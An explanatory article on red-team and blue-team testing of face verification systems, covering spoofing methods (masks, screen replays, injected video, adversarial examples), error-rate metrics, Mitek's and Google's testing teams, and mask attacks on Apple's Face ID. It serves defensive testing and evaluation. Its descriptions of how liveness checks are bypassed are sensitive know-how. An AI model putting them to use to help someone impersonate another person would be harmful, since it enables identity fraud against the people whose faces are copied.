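# Internal red-team and blue-team testing of face recognition systems

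## How face verification works and what red and blue teams do

Face recognition software compares the faces in images, either to verify or to identify someone. Face verification checks whether a face matches one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or a bank's app opens an account. Face identification searches for a face among many enrolled people, as when police run a photograph against a database. Most people encounter verification far more often. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) lists uses of verification that include phone unlocking, financial transactions, border control and catching people who apply for several driving licences under different names.

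In many of these settings no employee watches the camera, so the software alone has to catch impostors. Some companies that build it therefore assign some staff to attack the product (the red team) and others to defend and repair it (the blue team), and they repeat the exercise as the product and the attacks change. What the teams look for depends on how the system works.

### One login, step by step

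Suppose a customer opens her bank's app and holds her phone in front of her face. The camera records a short video or a few still frames. Software finds the face in each frame and draws a box around it, then usually rotates and scales the face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. This alignment matters a good deal. Kilany and Mahfouz cite work by Schroff and colleagues in which it raised the accuracy of a model named FaceNet from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors.

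The next step is liveness detection, which checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. According to the first part of the international standard ISO/IEC 30107 (ISO/IEC, 2023), this check can measure, for example, how skin and blood absorb light, how the iris reacts to light, or whether the person responds to an instruction. The standard treats liveness detection as one branch of "presentation attack detection", which covers any automatic way of telling an attack from a genuine attempt, but the industry mostly uses "liveness detection" to mean the whole field.

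A neural network then converts the face into a feature vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. Training teaches the network to produce similar vectors for pictures of the same person and dissimilar vectors for pictures of different people. The system compares the new vector with one it already holds. For phone unlocking, the stored vector comes from the owner's enrolment and stays on the phone. For opening an account, it comes from an identity document, either through a photograph the customer takes of it or through its chip, which the phone reads, according to *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies login technology.

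The comparison itself is short. One common measure of similarity between the new vector *x* and the stored vector *r* is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x, r) = (x · r) / (|x| |r|)

The system declares a match if s(x, r) ≥ t, where *t* is a threshold chosen by the maker or the customer's bank. For example, with vectors of only two numbers, if the customer's stored vector is (0.6, 0.8) and today's picture gives (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.96. A stranger whose picture gives (1, 0) scores 0.60. With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts the customer and rejects the stranger.

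No two pictures of a person are identical, so the system needs a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more customers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observes in its digital identity guidelines that designers usually favour security, because a rejected customer can try again.

Finally, the app or the bank's server acts on whether the face is live and whether it matches. If either check fails, the customer normally gets another attempt. NIST's guidelines allow five failures in a row, or ten if the system has liveness detection that meets their requirements, before the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds between attempts. The guidelines also accept a face only in combination with a physical device, such as the enrolled phone, so a thief who can imitate the customer's face still needs the device.

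Products differ in where these steps run. NIST permits the liveness decision to be made on the phone or on a server. It recommends doing the comparison on the phone because a central server offers more scope for large-scale attacks.

### Where attacks enter

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask, while the camera and the rest of the system work normally. ISO/IEC distinguishes impostors, who want the system to take them for someone else, from concealers, who want it not to recognise them. A thief trying to log in to someone else's bank account is an impostor. Concealment matters mostly for identification, where a wanted person may try to avoid being matched to a watchlist.

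In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images or video into the software in place of the camera's output. A working draft of a future ISO/IEC standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), places the attack after capture and before the software extracts features from the face. *Virtual camera detection* (2025), a paper on spotting such attacks, describes two versions. In the simpler one, the attacker plays prepared pictures or video of the victim. In the other, a real camera films the attacker and software swaps in the victim's face during the session, so the false face can turn or blink when prompted.

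Injection is hard for liveness detection to catch because much of that detection looks for traces of a physical fake, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the texture of a screen. An injected file need not contain any, since it can be made without filming a physical fake. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, notes that submitting forged documents digitally can likewise bypass checks that rely on assumptions about physical material and sensors. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes the method of getting data into the stream from the false face itself. A defender can therefore target either one, by checking that the video comes from a real camera or by checking the video for signs of forgery.

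An adversarial example is an image or worn pattern that an attacker has computed to make the recognition model give the wrong answer. It targets the step that turns a face into a vector. In the toy example, the stranger's picture gave (1, 0). Suppose the stranger finds pixel changes, too faint for a person to notice, that move the vector to about (0.75, 0.66). Its similarity to the customer's stored vector is now 0.98, well over the threshold, although a human would still see the stranger's face.

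The attacker still has to get the computed image to the model, either by injecting it as a file or by wearing it, for instance as a pattern on a pair of glasses. Wearing it is also a presentation attack. The categories overlap because "adversarial example" describes how the attacker made the image, while "presentation" and "injection" describe how it reaches the model.

An attacker who tampers with the app or its messages may not need a false face. If the phone runs the liveness check and reports "passed" to the server, an attacker who controls the phone may be able to send that report without passing the check. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists relevant defences, including authenticating the sensor and the channel between device and server. But the ISO/IEC 30107 series expressly excludes sensor replacement and the protection of traffic between parts of the system, so a product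 can do well in every test under that series and still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

### How testers count errors

Four rates appear often in test results. Each is a share of a different total, and quoting one as if it were another causes a lot of confusion in this field.

| Rate | Share of what | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons between two different people | The matcher treats them as the same person |
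| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | Attacks of one type | Liveness detection accepts the attack as live |
| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Genuine attempts | Liveness detection rejects a real user as an attack |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | Attempts of one attack type to impersonate someone | The whole system lets the impostor in |

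Companies advertise the false match rate most readily, but it is nearly irrelevant to a determined attacker. NIST asks for a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, measured under what testers call zero-effort conditions, in which the impostor is an ordinary person showing their own face. The rate does not measure how often a system would accept someone wearing a mask of the customer. The FIDO Alliance's rulebook includes a note, taken from the standard vocabulary, that zero-effort comparisons do not accurately model how a system behaves when impostors are present.

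IAPAR comes closest to what a bank wants to know, because an attack has to get past both liveness detection and matching. Imagine that a red team makes 1,000 attempts with one kind of mask, each modelled on an enrolled person. Liveness detection wrongly accepts 100 of them, so APCER is 10%. Of those 100, the matcher accepts 60 as the person in question. The system has let in 60 of 1,000:

IAPAR = 10% × 60% = 6%

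That would just meet NIST's guidelines, which recommend an IAPAR below 7%. APCER alone overstates the danger in this case, so a blue team wants both figures. If a repair halves the share of masks that pass liveness detection and nothing else changes, IAPAR falls to 3%. The team could get the same result by raising the match threshold until only 30% of the masks that pass liveness detection match, but more genuine customers would also fail.

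The 60% must be measured on the masks that passed liveness detection. Suppose the team switches liveness detection off, tests the matcher separately and finds that 90% of all the masks match. Multiplying 10% by 90% gives 9%, which is wrong. The masks that pass liveness detection may be worse likenesses than the rest, perhaps because a soft, blurry surface hides both the seams and the facial features. With other materials, the multiplied figure could be too low instead. ID R&D, a company that sells liveness detection, also raises the question of how the two parts correlate under attack, and the only dependable way to answer it is to test them together.

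If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would get in about 46% of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a mask that fails once in a given light will probably fail again, so the true figure is likely lower. Still, a 6% success rate per attempt is very different from 6% per attacker. ISO/IEC (2023), the testing part of the series, defines these rates and allows one "attack presentation" to mean either a single attempt or a transaction of several, so a reader has to check which of them a company counted.

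A system could achieve an IAPAR of 0% by rejecting everybody. To discourage that, the 2023 edition added RIAPAR, the sum of IAPAR and the false reject rate, which is the share of genuine transactions that the system refuses. A product with an IAPAR of 6% that refuses 4% of genuine transactions has a RIAPAR of 10%, and one that refuses everyone has a RIAPAR of 100%.

Averaging across attack types can also mislead. An attack type, which the standards call a species, is a class of attacks made in the same way, such as with one kind of mask. ISO/IEC give the example of two systems that each face ten types, with 100 attempts per type. The first stops 90% of all attacks but none of the tenth type. The second stops 85% of each type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get past it every time. The standard therefore defines APCER separately for each type.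 When a single number is needed, it uses the figure for the most successful type within a given level of attacker skill and resources.

Even a correctly calculated rate is a poor guide to how a product will handle other attacks, other testers or later changes to the product. Testers of ordinary matching accuracy can recruit a representative sample of people and expect similar results from another sample, but nobody can draw a representative sample of all possible masks. ISO/IEC warn that rates for one set of attacks do not carry over to a different set. Even with the same type of mask, a tester with more skill or better materials may do better. An APCER above zero proves that the attack can work, but little more. ISO/IEC also caution that slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. These products change often, which is a fairly strong argument for having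 people available who can attack the new version.

### Red, blue and purple teams

The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from American military planning in the early 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the US military in which the red side represented the Soviet Union and the blue side the United States. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, also had a red team and a blue team examine which contractor should get an experimental aircraft contract. In computer security, which later adopted the terms, a red team attacks an organisation's networks with its permission and a blue team defends them, often without advance warning so that the organisation can learn whether its defenders will notice an intruder.

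Chinese usage often reverses the colours. In Chinese military exercises, the home side is generally red and the opponent blue, so a Chinese technology company's "blue army" is usually its team of attackers.

In face recognition, the red team mainly attacks a product, and surprise matters less. It builds masks, prepares fake video, computes adversarial examples or reverse-engineers the app. The blue team studies the attacks that succeeded, then retrains a model, adjusts a threshold or fixes a flaw in the software. The red team then tries again.

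Kilany and Mahfouz describe a version of this loop for adversarial examples, in which developers break a model and then retrain it on the images that broke it. They add that models hardened this way resist the attacks they were trained on but remain vulnerable to others. Any internal exercise has a similar problem, because the blue team repairs only the weaknesses that the red team thought to test.

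A purple team combines the attacking and defending roles, or brings the two sides together for an exercise in which they share findings as they work. The red side can repeat an attack many times while the blue side adjusts the detector and watches how the detection rate changes, which is much faster than exchanging reports. But people who work this closely come to share assumptions, and an organisation may need to bring in people with other skills, or an outside firm, to challenge those assumptions.

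### Who does the testing, and what they know

Outside testers come in more than one kind, and the differences affect how much a result is worth.

- **An internal test** is the work of the maker's own staff. The maker decides what they attack, how long they spend and whether anyone else hears about it.
- **A commissioned test** brings in outsiders whom the maker pays and directs. They may have skills the maker lacks, but the maker still sets the scope and normally controls the report.
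- **An independent audit** is the work of outsiders who choose the scope themselves and may publish what they find, including when it embarrasses the maker.

Some arrangements fall in between. Under the FIDO Alliance's scheme, the vendor supplies the system and the software needed to test it, a laboratory accredited by the Alliance runs the tests, and the Alliance decides whether to grant the certificate. The vendor does not write the test plan, which is an advantage over a commissioned test, but the laboratory follows a fixed procedure and does not investigate beyond it. An optional self-attestation section in the same rules lets vendors vouch for their own error rates, so the scheme can contain figures from both insiders and outsiders.

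How much testers know about the system can vary, whoever employs them. In a white-box test, they have the model's design and parameters, and perhaps its defences. In a black-box test, they have none of this and must work from the outside. Kilany and Mahfouz add a semi-white-box case, in which the attacker needs the model to train a program that generates adversarial examples, but not afterwards. Someone who once had a copy of the model, such as a former employee, might be in roughly that position.

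Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box attacks are realistic in the real world, partly because companies seldom release their parameters. A company's own red team can ask for the parameters and use them to find weaknesses far more efficiently than an outsider could. Keeping the parameters secret also protects a system less than it seems to, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image an attacker computes against a different model can fool the target too.

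The two kinds of test also support different conclusions. A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, though perhaps one that no outsider would find. If a black-box attack succeeds, an outsider could probably find the weakness too. A failed black-box attack is harder to interpret, because the system may be sound or the testers may have lacked time, materials or luck.

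## Mitek's internal team: the cycle of attack and repair

Mitek, a San Diego company that sells identity checks to banks and other businesses, employs a team of hackers to get past its own products. Konstantin Simonchik, chief science officer of its subsidiary ID R&D, describes the team in an undated article for Mitek. The article is partly an advertisement, but it explains in some detail how the company organises the attacks.

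Mitek's permanent "Purple Team" grew out of an internal hacking contest that attracted some of the most inventive simulated frauds the company had seen. Mitek looked for members who knew both security and machine learning, and in some cases paired a data scientist with an experienced hacker. The team attacks the company's checks on faces, voices and documents. For faces, it uses realistic masks, videos replayed on screens, deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered pictures or video of a person) and injection attacks.

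Members also draw up attack trees. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, such as opening an account in someone else's name, and branches into the ways of reaching it: fooling the camera, bypassing it or tampering with the app. Each of these then divides into more specific methods. The tree makes it easier to notice a route that nobody has tried.

### Attackers who do not build the defence

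The team works separately from the data scientists who develop the models. It builds its own test sets, which can include attacks and unusual cases absent from the training data. Mitek assigns it a new round of attacks after each major model update or new AI feature. The company uses the findings when it decides whether to release a model, which gives the team a say but not a veto. Simonchik gives no example of a release that the team delayed or stopped, so it is hard to judge how much its objections count.

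The name "purple team" is slightly confusing because such a team normally combines attack and defence, yet Simonchik writes that the members "do not directly implement defenses" and that testing the models is their "sole mission". The same article later describes the team as having a "dual attack/defense mission". Most likely, its members attack the models, explain what they found, work alongside a separate blue side while it builds the repair, and then attack again. The team therefore functions as a red team, and "purple" describes how closely it works with the defenders.

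The division of roles matters most when the repair is ready for testing. People who built a repair want it to work, and they tend to test it on the cases they had in mind while building it. Attackers who had no part in it have less reason to be lenient. Simonchik compares the team to the "third line of defense" in a bank, which slightly overstates its independence. A bank's third line is internal audit, which reviews controls it did not help build, whereas hackers who have spent weeks helping developers with a patch have some stake in that patch. The team also works for Mitek, though it may be independent of the model's developers.

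No results from the team appear to be public. Simonchik does not give the number of attacks, their success rates or a comparison of a model before and after a repair. Mitek's published figures concern its products in use. In August 2025, Mitek announced an award for Digital Fraud Defender, which includes Purple Team testing as one of its layers. The company said that the product had found more than 3,000 injection attacks in one phishing campaign, but not how many it had missed, so the detection rate cannot be calculated.

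Mitek's software has also done well in outside tests. An ID R&D system caught every spoof in a US government evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. Mitek also took the top three places for still images in the 2026 LivDet-Face competition, which used attacks that entrants had not seen. These results reflect well on the product, but they do not show how much the Purple Team contributed, because a company with better training data and no such team might have done equally well.

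Publishing the number of attacks would show little about how well a system resists them. FaceTec, a rival company, says in its *Liveness Detection Security Report* (2023) that its internal red team made tens of millions of attacks over seven years, but gives no success rates. FaceTec also pays outsiders who beat its system. Two did so with slightly altered video in mid-2020, after the red team had been working for roughly four years. FaceTec says it then patched the flaw.

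### Google's two red teams

Google has published more about how its attackers and defenders work together, though not specifically on face recognition. According to Google, its traditional red team began in 2010 as a "20% project", which employees pursue alongside their main duties. The team plays a particular adversary, such as a government, a criminal or a malicious employee, and breaks into Google's own systems. Most exercises mainly test whether the defenders notice. During these exercises, the defenders can look up the red team's actions at any time, so that they do not waste effort chasing a colleague. The red team also reports new weaknesses to the product teams, who are supposed to fix the root cause.

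*How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes a separate team that attacks AI systems using the same basic method. An exploit against ordinary software usually works every time, but AI systems are probabilistic, and an attacker probes one until it starts to go wrong. The article compares this to social engineering (manipulating people into breaking security). The AI team also has few real incidents to learn from, so it relies more on research into what attackers might soon be able to do. Face recognition companies have more real incidents to study because fraudsters attack them constantly.

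The two teams often work together. The traditional hackers may break into an internal system that the AI specialists need for their part of the attack. Fabian and Rosenblatt add that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product. This is a reason to attack the whole face verification app as well as the model.

Both teams work under safety rules. The AI team must keep away from real customer data, so it creates synthetic accounts to attack. It also logs everything it does, and afterwards compares the log with what the blue team detected and missed. Because the log includes failed attacks as well as successful ones, the team can use it to calculate a success rate.

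### One round of the cycle

Neither Mitek nor Google has published a complete round of attack and repair for a face system, so the example below is invented. The product being tested is a bank's app for opening accounts.

The round starts with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. Here, a fraudster has a stolen identity document and some videos of its owner from social media, and wants to open an account in the owner's name. The fraudster has ordinary screens but cannot afford a custom mask, so the red team focuses on screen replays.

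The red team makes 200 attempts, using videos of colleagues who have agreed to take part. Liveness detection accepts 24 of them, or 12%.

Next, the blue team tries to reproduce the result. This can be difficult because liveness detection is sensitive to the phone and the lighting. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial systems on genuine users. In low light, one system wrongly rejected 66% of people on an iPhone 14 but only 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. In office light, it rejected almost nobody on either phone. The red team's log therefore needs to include the phone, the app version, the lighting and the distance. If the blue team follows the log and the attack rarely works, the log is probably missing a condition that matters.

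The engineers next diagnose why a replay was accepted, since different causes call for different repairs. They can look at the scores the model gave the 24 replays, and can run the original frames through the model without the app's compression.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores replays as confidently as live faces | Retrain it with replays labelled as attacks | New errors on other images |
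| Replays score worse than live faces but narrowly pass | Tighten the threshold | More genuine users fail |
| Compression removes the screen's texture before the image reaches the model | Change the capture software | Larger uploads, trouble on old phones |
| One device applies under many names | Add a rule on the server | Problems for people who share a device |

Repairs outside the face model can be very effective. Biometric Update's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (2026) describes a Mitek case in which fraudsters made more than 600 attempts to open accounts at a large US bank from a single phone. They varied the documents and selfies, and the bank's existing controls missed the pattern. Any one of those selfies might look fine by itself, but that many applications from one phone suggest fraud. After Mitek added signals for detecting injection, the system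 flagged 4.3% of transactions as suspicious. In 70% of the flagged cases, those signals were the only evidence of fraud.

The bank's approval rate meanwhile rose from 88.1% to 88.7%, so the extra checks do not seem to have turned away many genuine customers. This is weaker evidence than a measured BPCER, because the approval rate counts fraudsters as well as genuine customers and other things at the bank may have changed.

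In the invented round, the engineers find that the model gives the replays high scores even without compression. They add the red team's replays to the training data and retrain. The red team then tests again, this time with a screen model that it had kept out of training.

| Measure | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Replays accepted, original screens | 24 of 200 (12%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
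| Replays accepted, screen kept out of training | Not yet measured | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A company that published only the first row could say it had blocked five out of every six replays that used to work.

### Why the repair learned the red team's samples

Training adjusts a network until it separates the attacks in its training data from the genuine faces. The network can use any feature that separates them, even one that has little to do with screens in general. For example, a camera pointed at a screen often records moiré, the wavy bands that appear when the screen's grid of pixels does not line up with the camera's. The spacing of the bands depends on both grids and on the distance between them. If all the replays in training came from a few screens, at the same distance in the same office, the network could reduce its errors by learning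 those particular bands. It could also learn the tint of those screens or the reflection of the office's ceiling lights.

The network then does very well against the original screens. But what it has learned helps little against a screen with a finer grid, which produces different bands or none that the camera can resolve. This is overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its samples instead of what makes something an attack.

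Overfitting may also explain part of the rise in rejected users. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) describes the visible traces of an attack as weak, easy to confuse with harmless features, and dependent on the camera, the lighting and the kind of fake. A customer with glare on her glasses may be rejected because she resembles one of the red team's replays.

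The held-out screen reveals the problem because the network could not have learned its peculiarities. If the model had learned something general about screens from the repair, the two acceptance rates should be close, unless the new screen was harder to detect from the start. To rule this out, the team should also run the old model against the new screen. If the old model also accepts 24 of 200 replays there, the repair has cut acceptance from 12% to 2% on the familiar screens but only from 12% to 9% on the unfamiliar one. With 200 attempts in each test, the gap between 2% and 9% is very unlikely to be luck, but the drop from 12% to 9% easily could be.

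Even the smaller drop may overstate the repair's effect. The new model rejects more genuine users, so it may simply be stricter. The team could have tightened the old model's threshold until it also rejected 2.5% of genuine users, which would have blocked some replays without retraining. A fair comparison would set both models to the same BPCER. The retrained model might then be no better than the old one on the held-out screen.

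Research suggests that a new screen need not cause this many errors. Feng, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing*, trained a model on three of the four screen types in a public dataset and tested it on the fourth. The error rate, averaged over attacks and genuine faces, was about 0.02%, and earlier methods did similarly well. A rate of 9% would therefore suggest that the red team's samples covered an unusually narrow range of conditions, and the obvious remedy is to collect replays from more screens, rooms and phones.

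Larger changes are harder to handle. When Feng and colleagues trained on printed photos and tested on screens, or the reverse, the error was 0.83%. In another dataset, where the lighting, camera and attack materials all changed together, it was between 2% and 3%.

Unfamiliar masks can be even harder to detect. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) tested five research models on printed stretch-fabric masks that were absent from their training data. It measured each model's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the model accepts attacks as often as it rejects genuine faces. When people wore the masks, the average rate ranged from about 2% for the best model to 28% for the worst. The worst model's results also varied widely depending on which datasets were used to train it.

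*Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025) reports average accuracies of 48% to 57% for some models trained on one dataset and tested on others. That is roughly what random guessing would achieve if attacks and genuine faces were equally common.

A red team should therefore withhold whole attack types as well as individual screens. It has to choose them before the repair begins and keep the samples away from the developers. It also needs to replace the withheld attack types and screens regularly, because once the developers have adjusted the model several times in response to results on an "unseen" screen, that screen no longer works as an unseen test, even if no picture of it entered the training data.

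Mitek's separate test sets could serve this purpose. Simonchik also writes that the team's findings go straight back into product development, but doesn't say whether the attack samples do too. If they do, the team needs new samples for the next test. On its page for *Digital Fraud Defender*, Mitek says it trains its models for specific threats, to detect the "unique artifacts" of new kinds of fraud. That sounds likely to cause overfitting. But on another page, Mitek says it examines several layers of the media rather than focusing only on the most popular deepfake generators. Results on held-out attacks would show which description is more accurate.

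### What the repair costs genuine users

Raising BPCER from 1.0% to 2.5% turns away 1,500 more genuine users in every 100,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common the attack is. Suppose there are 100 replay attempts for every 100,000 genuine users. If all the fraudsters use the red team's original screens, the repair stops 10 more attempts and turns away 150 more genuine users for each one. If they all use unfamiliar screens, and the drop from 12% to 9% is real, it stops 3 more and turns away 500 more genuine users for each. Fraudsters have no reason to buy the same screens as the red team, so the second figure is probably closer to the truth.

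A second attempt helps some rejected customers, but those rejected because of their phone or dim lighting will probably fail again.

The 2.5% may be too low, depending on where the team measured it. The makers of the nine systems that Howard and colleagues tested had aimed for a BPCER of 1%. The testers photographed 634 paid volunteers and counted how many systems stayed below 3% on all three phones. Seven did in office light with a staff member guiding the volunteer, four did when volunteers took the picture themselves with an automatic capture app, and only one did in low light. On average, low light multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by about four. If the same ratio applied to the invented app, its 2.5% would become roughly 9% in dim rooms.

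Doing well on both counts is possible but apparently difficult. Paravision (2026) reports that its own system was the only passive one (one that does not ask the user to move or respond) to meet all the thresholds in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 test of liveness detection.

The red team can measure this trade-off, but it should not settle it alone. Attackers get credit for the attacks they find and seldom hear from customers who could not open an account. Developers and sales staff have the opposite bias. In the invented round, a team with a say in the release would have good reason to send the repair back, because it turns away 1,500 more genuine users per 100,000 and may not have improved detection of attacks that use screens the red team does not own.

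### Keeping old repairs in place

If the engineers collect more varied replays, retrain again and the new model passes, the red team adds its replays to a permanent regression test. This is a library of past attacks and genuine faces that every later version must be tested on before release. Software teams do the same with old bugs, but machine learning needs the practice even more because retraining can change a model's behaviour on images unrelated to the repair.

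*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) gives a measure of this. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. For a library of *N* cases:

negative flip rate = (cases right before and wrong now) / N

In a hypothetical library of 1,000 recorded attacks, the old model accepts 50. The new model rejects 35 of those 50 but accepts 25 that the old model rejected. It accepts 40 in total, so the overall error falls from 5% to 4%. The negative flip rate is 2.5%, and if all 25 flips involve one kind of paper mask, the update has brought back a vulnerability that the company had fixed. As with APCER, the team should therefore count flips separately for each attack type.

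Losses like this can be much larger. *DevFD* (2025) reports that an existing detector of forged faces lost 40.72% of its performance on earlier tasks while learning a new type of manipulation, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing the old attacks into each round of retraining helps prevent it, but the old recordings then no longer provide an independent test, so the library also needs some that are never used for training.

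An update can also make a model easier to attack without causing new mistakes on the stored images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an updated model may still classify an image correctly but be fooled by a slightly altered copy that the old model resisted. Replaying a fixed library of recordings won't reveal this, so the red team has to compute new adversarial examples against each version. Recordings also bypass the camera, so after a change to the capture software or the supported phones, someone has to hold the masks and screens in front of a phone again.

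## Apple's Face ID: masks made for development and masks made by outsiders

Apple makes both the camera and the software for Face ID, the face verification system it introduced with the iPhone X in 2017. Its engineers could also decide what the camera records, whereas Mitek's software has to work with whatever phone a customer owns. Apple's engineers attacked the system with masks during development, and outsiders began their own attacks before the phone went on sale.

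### How Face ID checks a face

When someone raises the phone or taps its screen, Face ID looks for a face and checks that the eyes are open and directed at the phone. It then projects more than 30,000 dots of infrared light, according to Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017). The phone calculates a depth map from the way the face distorts the pattern of dots. The camera also takes a flat infrared picture. A printed photograph has no depth, so it should fail, although photographs had fooled earlier phones such as the Samsung Galaxy S8.

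The phone randomizes the order of the flat pictures and depth maps and digitally signs the data, which makes an old recording harder to reuse. One neural network then compares the face with the owner's stored data, and Apple trained a separate network to spot photos and masks. A good mask has roughly the right depth, so the gaze check and this second network are the main defenses against it.

Apple put the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's iPhone X at about 1 in 1,000,000. This is 100 times stricter than the false match rate NIST asks for, but both rates describe people who show their own faces. The phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts, and five strangers with one try each would have a combined chance of about 1 in 200,000.

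Face ID also updates its stored data about the owner's face after enrolment. If it narrowly rejects a face and the user immediately enters the passcode, it captures the face again and adds the result to that data for a limited time. This helps it recognise an owner who has grown a beard. But someone else who knows the passcode could train it to accept a second face in the same way, which makes several of the outside tests harder to interpret.

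### What Apple said about its masks

At the launch in September 2017, the Apple executive Phil Schiller said the company's engineers had worked with professional mask makers and makeup artists in Hollywood. He showed a picture of very lifelike faces and described them as "actual masks used by the engineering team to train the neural network". Bkav (2017), a Vietnamese security company, later quoted this description back at Apple.

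Schiller did not say how many masks the engineers had tried or how often the masks had unlocked the phone. *We Tried Really Hard To Beat Face ID—and Failed (So Far)* (WIRED, 2017) points out that he also did not say the finished system blocked them all. The masks in the picture had fixed eyes, so they may not have been much of a test for a system that checks where the user is looking.

Apple did not say whether the engineers had kept any masks out of training to test the finished network. Schiller also did not mention a separate red team, so the engineers who trained the network may also have evaluated it. The artists came from outside Apple, but the test was internal and Apple did not publish the results.

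### Relatives

The Wall Street Journal tested whether fraternal twins, identical triplets and a silicone mask could unlock a review phone. Only the triplets, who were eight years old, succeeded, according to 9to5Mac (2017). Other reviewers got conflicting results with identical twins. Mashable tested two pairs, and in both the second twin could unlock a phone enrolled to the first, but the one pair Business Insider tested could not do this.

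After the phone went on sale, a ten-year-old boy unlocked his mother's by looking at it. His father, Attaullah Malik, quoted in Fortune (2017), wrote that the parents had only just finished setting up Face ID, so the phone had hardly had time to learn the boy's face. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) describes a video of two half-brothers unlocking the same phone. This is weaker evidence, because brothers who share a phone may also share its passcode and could have unintentionally trained Face ID to accept both of them.

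Testing with Hollywood masks, however many, would not have shown Apple that Face ID can mistake one triplet for another. A triplet is a live person looking at the phone, so the gaze check and the anti-spoofing network are right to accept him, and the error is in the matching. To measure that error, a company has to recruit people who are related to each other.

Apple evidently knew about the problem. It joked about evil twins at the launch and warned in its 2017 guide that the odds were "different" for twins, lookalike siblings and children under 13, but gave no number. The reviewers therefore confirmed a limit that Apple had already disclosed.

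### WIRED's masks

WIRED spent thousands of dollars trying to copy the face of one of its writers, David Pierce. It hired Marc Rogers, a researcher at the internet security company Cloudflare who had been among the first to break Apple's fingerprint reader, and a makeup artist, who took a cast of Pierce's face and made masks in five materials. The artist spent 17 hours putting in thousands of eyebrow hairs, according to KQED's *Security Firm Says Extremely Creepy Mask Cracks iPhone X's Face ID*. The masks had eyeholes so that the wearer's own eyes could move.

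None of WIRED's masks fooled Face ID. WIRED's attempt was more serious than the Wall Street Journal's, whose mask seems to have used only one material, had no eyebrows and left a visible border around the edge. WIRED also had an advantage over most thieves, since Pierce sat still for the cast.

Rogers concluded that Apple must have tested a range of materials itself. That seems a reasonable guess, and WIRED's failure is probably the best outside evidence that the in-house masks helped. But Face ID only accepts or rejects a face, without giving a score, so WIRED could not tell how close it had come. It also could not tell whether the anti-spoofing network had detected the masks as fakes or the matcher had rejected them as a poor likeness. If the matcher rejected them, Apple's work with masks may have had little to do with the result.

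### Bkav's masks

A week after the iPhone X went on sale, Bkav published a video of a much cruder mask unlocking one. The mask combined a 3D-printed frame with a handmade nose and flat printed eyes, and Bkav said it cost about $150. The company started work when it received the phone on 5 November and announced the result five days later. Four masks failed before the fifth succeeded, according to Cult of Mac's *Hackers claim they fooled Face ID with cheap mask*.

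Bkav also makes smartphones, so it had a commercial reason to embarrass Apple. But it also had experience in this field, having shown in 2008 that pictures could fool face recognition on laptops.

Many people suspected that the phone had learned to accept the mask. A Reuters reporter saw the mask appear to work every time in several demonstrations, according to Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple's iPhone X* (2017). But Bkav's vice president, Ngo Tuan Anh, declined to enrol a face from scratch and then try the mask. Anh said that the phone and mask had to be at very specific angles and that refining the mask could take up to nine hours.

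Bkav replied that it had never entered the passcode while making the mask. If that is true, the phone could not have learned from near misses. The company added that the mask stopped working when someone moved the phone, whereas a phone that had learned the mask would have accepted it from other positions. This argument is weaker, because a phone might learn to recognize a mask only from the angle at which it had seen it. Face ID can also update itself after a successful match, so the mask's first success may have made later ones easier.

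*Security company says a mask fooled Face ID on iPhone X* (Johnson, 2017) reports a complaint from Paul Norris of the security company Tripwire that Bkav had not disclosed how many attempts it made. A thief would have five tries, all within 48 hours of the last unlock. Bkav answered that it was proving a principle and that the limit applied only to a real attack. It did not explain how it had kept testing after repeated failures without entering the passcode.

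On 27 November, Bkav released a second video with a new mask that cost about $200. This time the demonstrator deleted the stored face on camera, enrolled his own and showed that the gaze check was on. The mask then unlocked the phone at the first attempt, according to MacRumors' *iPhone X Face ID Again Unlocked With Mask*. If the video is genuine, it rules out the theory that the phone had learned to accept the mask. It also suggests that printed eyes could pass the gaze check, a possibility that had surprised Rogers when he heard about the first mask.

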